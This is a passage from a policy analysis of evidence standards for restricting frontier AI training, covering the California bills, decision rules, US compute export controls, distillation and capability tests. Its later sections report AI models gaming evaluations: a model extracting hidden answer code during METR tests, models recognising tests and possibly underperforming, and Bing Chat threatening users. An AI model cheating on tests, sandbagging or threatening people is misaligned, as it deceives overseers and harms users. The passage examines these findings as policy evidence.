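Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies know most about their own models and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since a plaintiff can use the documents in court.

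They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory get less study, and harms without precedent leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. They see another source of bias in industry, which employs or funds a large share of AI researchers.

Casper and colleagues also describe a history of industries calling for more research to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and set his words beside similar passages from the congressional letter against SB 1047. They add that five of the seventeen signatories of *A Path* had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the statement did not specify these ties. The ties are a fair reason to read the statement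 with care, but they do not show that the standard is wrong, because people with an interest in delay can also be right that the evidence is weak.

The stronger part of their reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules impose little burden and supply the missing information. They list fifteen, including requirements to register frontier models, document compute use, obtain outside risk assessments and report incidents. They argue that these rules would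 lead to harsher ones, as some fear, only if the information persuaded policymakers.

By these definitions, SB 1047's safety protocol and audits were process rules, and its ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk was substantive. SB 53 kept mostly process rules and matches several items on the list.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, and Casper and colleagues concede that stricter rules need careful analysis of costs and benefits. A compute cap or training ban is plainly a substantive rule, so the case for process rules does little to justify either. The two sides mainly disagree about what the default should be while evidence is missing, and who must produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues would legally require developers to produce it. That works only if the evidence arrives before the harm and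 developers do not treat the documents as a formality. To guard against the latter, Casper and colleagues also want courts to be able to compare one company's documents with another's.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its first edition, in January 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly.

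The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the term but no longer mentions sudden leaps in its definition. It states that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions and may even do harm, and that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable. The downsides of acting early sound somewhat worse than in the first edition. The report again makes no policy recommendations.

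It does describe how uneven the evidence is. There is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing has also become harder. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release, and models more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. More research may therefore not settle the matter in time for legislators.

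Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several developers facing the same dilemma released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. But adding safeguards to a finished model burdens a developer far less than giving up the model, so these decisions do not show that the same evidence would justify restricting training.

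### A simple decision rule

A short formula can weigh false alarms against missed alarms. Let p be the probability of a harm if the government does not restrict training, L the loss if the harm occurs, r the share of the expected harm that the restriction would avert, and C the cost of restricting, including the benefits people lose. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Restricting is better when

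C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

The probability at which restriction becomes worthwhile is therefore C / (r × L). Take an invented example in which the restriction costs $200 billion, the harm would cost $10 trillion, and the restriction would avert half of it. Then

p = $200 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 4%

A government that accepted these figures should restrict training if it thought the harm was more than 4% likely. It would not need to think the harm was probable or proven. The table changes one input at a time.

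| Change to the example | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Cost of $100 billion | 2% |
| Cost of $400 billion | 8% |
| Restriction averts 10% of the harm | 20% |
| Restriction averts all of the harm | 2% |
| Loss of $1 trillion | 40% |
| Loss of $100 trillion | 0.4% |

If C is greater than r × L, no probability of the loss is high enough to justify the limit. The minimum damage in SB 1047's definition of critical harm is $500 million. With r at 0.5, a certain loss of that size would justify spending at most $250 million. A $500 million threshold may be suitable for triggering a safety protocol, but it would be far too low for a ban that costs hundreds of billions.

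The participants in the California dispute differ on nearly every input. Bommasani and colleagues ask for evidence of marginal risk, which means a better estimate of p that counts only the probability AI adds. Casper and colleagues think the available evidence tends to understate the danger. Newsom's point about small models concerns r, since a rule that covers only large models averts less of the harm. His worry about innovation concerns C. A government acting alone also gets a lower r if developers elsewhere build the same model, and r could be negative if a less careful developer takes the lead.

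The rule also makes the argument for process regulation more precise by showing that a cheap measure can pass on weak evidence even if it prevents only a small share of the harm. Suppose a reporting requirement costs $50 million and prevents a thousandth of the $10 trillion harm. The probability needed to justify it is then $50 million / $10 billion, or 0.5%, an eighth of the figure for the restriction.

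Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate p. Arvind Narayanan, who also signed *A Path*, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that probabilities of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a serious objection to presenting 4% as a measurement, and surveys that estimate p do not remove it. But a government that declines to estimate p must still decide whether to restrict training. If it accepts the other three figures and decides not to, it is acting as though p were below 4%.

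The rule is least helpful when L is enormous. If L is $1,000 trillion, which may be low for anyone who counts human extinction, restriction in the example requires a probability of only 0.04%. No test or survey can distinguish 0.04% from 0.02%, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how one values the loss rather than on evidence. People who oppose restriction in such a case usually have to dispute r or C.

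### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The rule treats restriction as a one-time decision, but a government can also wait and learn. Suppose half the experts it trusts put p at 9%, the other half put p at 1%, and the government weights the two groups equally. The average is 5%, above the 4% in the example, so restricting now has an expected net benefit of $250 billion − $200 billion = $50 billion.

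Suppose a year of research would reveal which group is right. If the probability is 9%, the government restricts training and gains $450 billion − $200 billion = $250 billion. If it is 1%, the government leaves training alone and gains nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting is worth $125 billion on average, more than twice as much as acting at once. This is a good argument for waiting even when the average estimate already favours restriction.

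It assumes, however, that the restriction would work as well a year later. Models may spread beyond recall in the meantime, the harm may already have happened, or governments may lose the ability to act at all, as some advocates of early limits argue. If r after the wait is r′, the value of waiting in billions of dollars is

0.5 × (0.09 × r′ × 10,000 − 200) = 450 × r′ − 100

When r′ is one third, this equals the $50 billion from acting now. Waiting is better if a later restriction could still avert more than a third of the harm, and worse if it could avert less. The two sides could therefore agree on every current probability and still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect different things to become irreversible.

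Unreliable tests reduce the value of waiting. If the year's research gave the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth at most $85 billion, and r′ would have to stay above about 0.41. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would make this worse, since the errors would mostly be failures to detect a real danger.

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because investment is lost or because agencies and companies come to depend on the rules. If the government could lift the restriction after a year at a total cost of $40 billion, restricting first and lifting the restriction if p turned out to be 1% would be worth 0.5 × $250 billion − 0.5 × $40 billion = $105 billion. That is better than waiting unless r′ stays above about 0.46. So a reliable way to lift a restriction reduces the evidence needed to impose it, provided the research can continue in the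 meantime. A limit on training may partly prevent that research.

Governments that wait for evidence usually have to wait for legislation afterwards too. SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047, and at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, frontier training compute would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. A blueprint like the one Bommasani and colleagues proposed could remove much of the legislative delay if legislators enacted the responses in advance, so that a test result brought a measure into force without a new bill.

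## US limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power

The US government already restricts Chinese developers' access to training compute. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. On 19 November 2026 it extended the requirement to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau acted under an existing law and did not have to meet the high standard of evidence that Bommasani and colleagues wanted for "highly committal" AI policy.

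### From chips to rented computing power

The Bureau rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. The government had already limited exports by Nvidia and AMD in late August through notices to the two companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

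Nvidia then designed two chips for China that were legal to export, the A800 and H800. They had slower links between chips but did AI calculations nearly as fast as the originals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test and added one based on performance relative to chip area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the revision as closing loopholes and cites press reports of further updates at least once a year.

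| Rule | Main technical criterion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | Licence to export to China |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips, at any link speed | Licence for China and more countries |
| January 2025 (AI diffusion) | The same chips, and closed model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Worldwide licensing, rescinded before companies had to comply |
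| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review of exports to China |
| November 2026 | Access to more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group | Licence to supply chips for serving Chinese companies |

The AI diffusion rule came closest to a worldwide compute cap. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its licensing system for chips and closed (unpublished) model weights. The rule would also have capped most countries outside a group of close allies at about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes part of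 the pressure against the rule to protests from industry and allied governments. Those protests were about the rule's cost, and the administration could abandon it without evidence that the danger had shrunk.

The Bureau loosened its policy again in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 by default, but it now considers each application on its merits. The H200 has more than three times the TPP that brought a chip under the 2022 rule.

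None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. The Bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that exemption. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Under export law, they count as knowing this if they are aware that it is highly probable.

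Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If they achieve half their peak speed at 16-bit precision, they perform

(12,000,000 / 16) × 10^12 × 0.5 = 3.75 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At that rate, a training run would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. The limit is therefore strict by frontier standards, although it applies to computing capacity rather than the total compute of any one run.

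The Bureau can apply a capacity limit without finding out what the chips are computing. The limit also restricts inference, which most compute thresholds don't cover. To spare some harmless uses, the Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Morrison Foerster expect data centre operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. That would help with experiments and serving users, but much less with a single large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly.

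The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these countries if the exporter files certain reports.

### The evidence the government offered

In 2022 the Bureau argued that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. It later described the chips covered by the 2022 and 2023 rules as "critical for military advantage". In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the Bureau argues that rented computing power can train and run models capable of supporting military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because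 of a recent executive order, so the term does not imply any particular level of ability.)

This reasoning is based on what a model could do for a hostile government, not on any test of one. The link to weapons is plausible but indirect, since the limits apply to a Chinese shopping company's chatbot as well as a military laboratory. The aim is also partly competitive. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

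Two months earlier, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made more specific allegations in a joint advisory on the distillation of American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory is evidence that these companies broke American companies' terms of use and saved time and money by doing so, but it is not direct evidence that their models are dangerous.

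The timing of the November rule was also partly political. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the Bureau issued the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict chip exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The case was evidence that companies could evade the existing controls, but it gave officials little new information about what Chinese models could do.

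### Procedure and judicial review

The Bureau issued the October 2022, October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 rules as interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The latest took effect on the day it was published, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide computing power above the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster consider some of the Bureau's statements about whether past arrangements were legal open to challenge, understandably, since the Bureau had earlier advised that remote access was not an export.

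The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. The government did not need outside scientists to agree, and no body like the EU's scientific panel had a vote.

The legal basis for these limits is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the government to use export controls only as far as necessary, for example to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country to the detriment of US security. This standard is fairly demanding as written, but the Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual grounds for court review.

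Courts can still hear claims that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Act did not allow the Commerce Department to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear statutory command. A chip maker that argued only that the military evidence was weak would be unlikely to succeed. Judges would almost never weigh that evidence, though they might in a dispute over a limit on American developers.

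### Whether the limits work

The best public evidence that the limits have reduced China's computing power is a comparison of data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

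A site with 7% of another's capacity would be roughly 20 months behind if capacity at the largest sites grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier training compute. The export controls probably explain part of the gap, particularly because the US and its allies also restrict the machines China needs to make advanced chips. But nobody knows how much Huawei would have produced without the controls, and Chinese developers also use chips in other places.

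Many of those chips are foreign. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about a kilowatt, so that is enough power for 1.5 million of them. This is similar to the largest known data centre, although the chips in China are presumably spread over many sites. The estimate relies partly on private data that the firm sells.

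The public trade figures are suggestive but harder to interpret. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues point to the average price of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, as a sign of AI hardware.

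Prices also suggest that the limits make computing power scarcer. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported shortly before the November rule that a rack of Nvidia B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market. High prices show that buyers have trouble getting chips but can still get some.

Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 article in *The Business Times*. That would require the new rule to close every route to those data centres, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

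### Distillation as a way round the limits

Distillation lets a company benefit from computing power that it cannot buy. When a Chinese developer asks an American model millions of questions, the American company's chips do the work of producing the answers. Training on those answers is cheap. With 10 billion tokens and a student model of 100 billion parameters, it takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

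or a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens. The American agencies describe companies sharing bulk subscriptions and sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", to hide where the requests come from.

A limit on chips cannot prevent distillation, so the government would also have to control who uses finished models. But the student model still needs a capable base model, and pre-training that base takes far more compute than the distillation. The agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In a November 2026 Reuters report, a US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, strong Chinese models are weaker evidence against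 the chip limits than they first appear, since the companies may have copied abilities that they could not have developed with their own chips.

### Objections from China and from chip makers

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls after the October 2022 rule, and that December China brought a case at the World Trade Organization. The US government replied that the WTO should not judge national security matters. China therefore had no outside body to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Reuters reported that in talks with the US in July 2026, Chinese officials also defended distillation, calling it a standard technique.

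Nvidia called the AI diffusion rule "misguided", and in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the export controls as a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. He may be right about the incentive, since a Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that Huawei has not yet made up the difference, but it does not show what will happen over ten years. Nvidia has a large financial interest in the controls. It took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government began to require licences for the H20, a slower chip designed for China.

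Cloud companies outside the United States have lost business too. According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia told these companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, which one source said would "definitely hurt business". *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia later warned customers they could be sued under the new rule for serving Chinese clients. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order.

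### Applying the same approach to American developers

A limit on computing capacity would be easier to enforce inside the United States, where officials can inspect a data centre and demand its records. But a cap that covered only data centres on American soil would leave a gap, because a developer could train its model abroad. The chip controls had a similar gap for four years because they did not cover remote access, even though the Bureau's position on it had been public since 2009.

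The legal authority for these export controls would not cover limits on domestic training. The Export Control Reform Act mainly concerns items that leave the country or change hands abroad, and an American company that trains a model on its own chips in the United States exports nothing. The government would need a different statute to limit that training, probably one without the same protection from judicial review.

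The evidence would also be of limited use in justifying limits on American companies. The case against Chinese access depends largely on who would control the resulting models, so the government can restrict a Chinese company from training a model that it would let an American company train. To limit the American company, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous even if that company developed it, for example because the company could not control it or prevent others from misusing it. Neither the military argument nor the distillation advisory addresses this.

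Much of the cost of the export controls falls on Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies, and American AI developers may gain from weaker competition. Under the earlier decision rule, a government that gives little weight to foreign losses will assign a low C, so it can justify a restriction at a lower probability of harm. Nvidia is an American company that does lose from the controls, and its complaints have had some effect on policy. Much more of the cost of a limit on domestic training would fall on American companies, their investors and their customers. Such a limit could also reduce the lead over China that Moolenaar wants the controls to protect, so whether the US could slow its own companies without losing that lead depends partly on how well the controls work.

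## Claude Mythos Preview and capability tests as triggers

To justify limiting an American developer's training, the government would need evidence about what that developer's own models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one of the company's models had provided enough evidence for binding rules, but not yet for limits on training.

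### From disclosure to binding tests

Amodei explains that Anthropic had asked for less until then because it did not know what form AI's risks would take or how to test for them. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but a law written at that stage could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. Amodei adds that Anthropic's own safety policy had this problem. When a company sets requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, and expected the information they produced to help legislators write more precise rules later.

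Amodei's main evidence that this stage is over is Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and showed that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. The essay gives no test results to support this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured an early version's general skill at software tasks and found it was near the upper limit of what its tests could measure. This result is consistent with Amodei's account but does not show how much damage the model could do to a well-defended network.

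Amodei proposes that independent evaluators test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Compute would serve only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and the government would have no power to stop a training run.

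Amodei expects that governments may need stricter measures, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. He doesn't specify what evidence would show this, though he later argued for slower development in essays of September and November. Aircraft mainly endanger people once someone flies them, so a regulator can wait until an aircraft exists and then inspect it. Enriched uranium is dangerous even in storage, because someone may steal it, so governments control its production. A limit on training therefore needs evidence that a model would be dangerous even if its developer never released it.

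Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some merit, since a rich company can afford testing more easily than a poorer rival. But the compute threshold would exempt small developers, and the rule would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic's control of the evidence is a bigger problem, because outsiders can check what Amodei says about the company's models only as far as the company lets them.

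### How a capability trigger works

A capability trigger needs a definition of a dangerous ability, tests that would reveal it, a pass mark, and a measure that takes effect when a model reaches that mark. Large developers already have such triggers in their voluntary "if-then" frameworks, which commit them to add specified protections if a model reaches a given ability. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the lower threshold.

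In these frameworks, the company fills in all four parts and judges the result. It can also revise the parts, as SB 53 allows. Amodei considers this power to revise an advantage, because a company can drop a useless test much faster than a legislature can. But a company under commercial pressure can also move the pass mark just as a model approaches it.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a much stricter measure. If a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, delays any runs already scheduled, and stops developing and releasing similar models. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. The first developer then investigates, adds protections, and resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold. The paper describes four versions of the scheme.

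| Version | What holds developers to it | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a single auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | Law, with fines | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

The fourth version would turn a capability test into a pre-development restriction, so a result at one company could delay a training run that another company had not yet started. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt this version, though they warn that legislation is slow, that companies may lobby for weak requirements, and that a regulator may be reluctant to enforce them.

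They do not set the danger threshold, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. A pause is so intrusive that the threshold should be very high, but it will then miss some dangerous models. They also do not define which models count as "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people who agree on that can still disagree about which models qualify.

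Companies could also use a pause against competitors. A leading company might falsely report a danger to hold the others back, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome any pause that gave it time to catch up. Developers could keep improving their algorithms during the pause, which could make AI abilities jump when it ended. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and whistleblower protection to guard against false reports. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the scheme and that the case for its benefits rests on plausible arguments.

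### Time horizons as a pass mark

A trigger needs a scale on which to place the pass mark. METR's "time horizon" is the best known. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the probability that the model succeeds, t the time the task takes a person, h the model's time horizon, and b a number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

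The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a law set its threshold at 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, a model starting from 27 hours would reach it in about nine months at the faster rate and about eighteen at the slower rate.

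The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 10% of the time on tasks of 243 hours. An employer would care about the first figure, but an attacker who can try many times and can tell when an attempt has worked may care more about the second. A threshold for dangerous capabilities should therefore probably use a success rate well below 50%.

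The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would activate a trigger about four months too early or too late. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

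The scores are least certain near the top of the scale, where a trigger would most likely be set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally because the test was nearly saturated, with few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the early version of Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Both intervals contain 24 hours, so if a law had set its limit there, neither a regulator nor Anthropic could have shown whether either model was over it.

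Harder tests reduce the problem for a while. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. A government could afford this, since the computing time for a run of 10^26 operations costs about 70 times as much. But if the tasks have to lengthen as fast as the models' time horizon, the human hours needed would grow tenfold each year.

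Even a precise time horizon does not measure danger. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and the chart does not estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. A trigger based on time horizons alone could be set off by a model that programs very well but has poor judgement,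 and such a model may or may not be dangerous.

### A laboratory trial in biology

A direct way to test a model for a dangerous ability is to see what people can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 used the internet alone. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

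The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) did so with AI and five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

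This is a useful check on written tests. The novices could use OpenAI's o3, whose virology score the California Report had cited as a sign of growing risk. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Experts in a related forecasting study had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others.

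However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a law restricted any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. These models would easily avoid the restriction if the government had to prove the doubling, but they would be restricted if the developer had to prove a smaller effect, because the range extends above 2. The same experiment would therefore lead to opposite decisions depending on who carried the burden of proof.

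Trials like this are also slow. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication, and at the rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of the best models more than quadruples over that period. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

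In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Evaluators cannot safely ask anyone to make a new weapon, so they have to test related skills and infer the rest. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

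### Unreliable models and dependent evaluators

A model's behaviour during a test can raise or lower its score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Cheating makes general skill harder to measure, but breaking into a test arguably demonstrates the ability that a cybersecurity trigger is meant to detect.

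Underperformance is more worrying for a regulator because it leads to missed alarms. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise tests, which may make underperformance more common. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluators judged it unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. They based this on an AI review of the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made them more confident that the results were not misleading. A regulator using this method would partly be trusting the company it was examining.

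Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the ability would certainly lead to the harm. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

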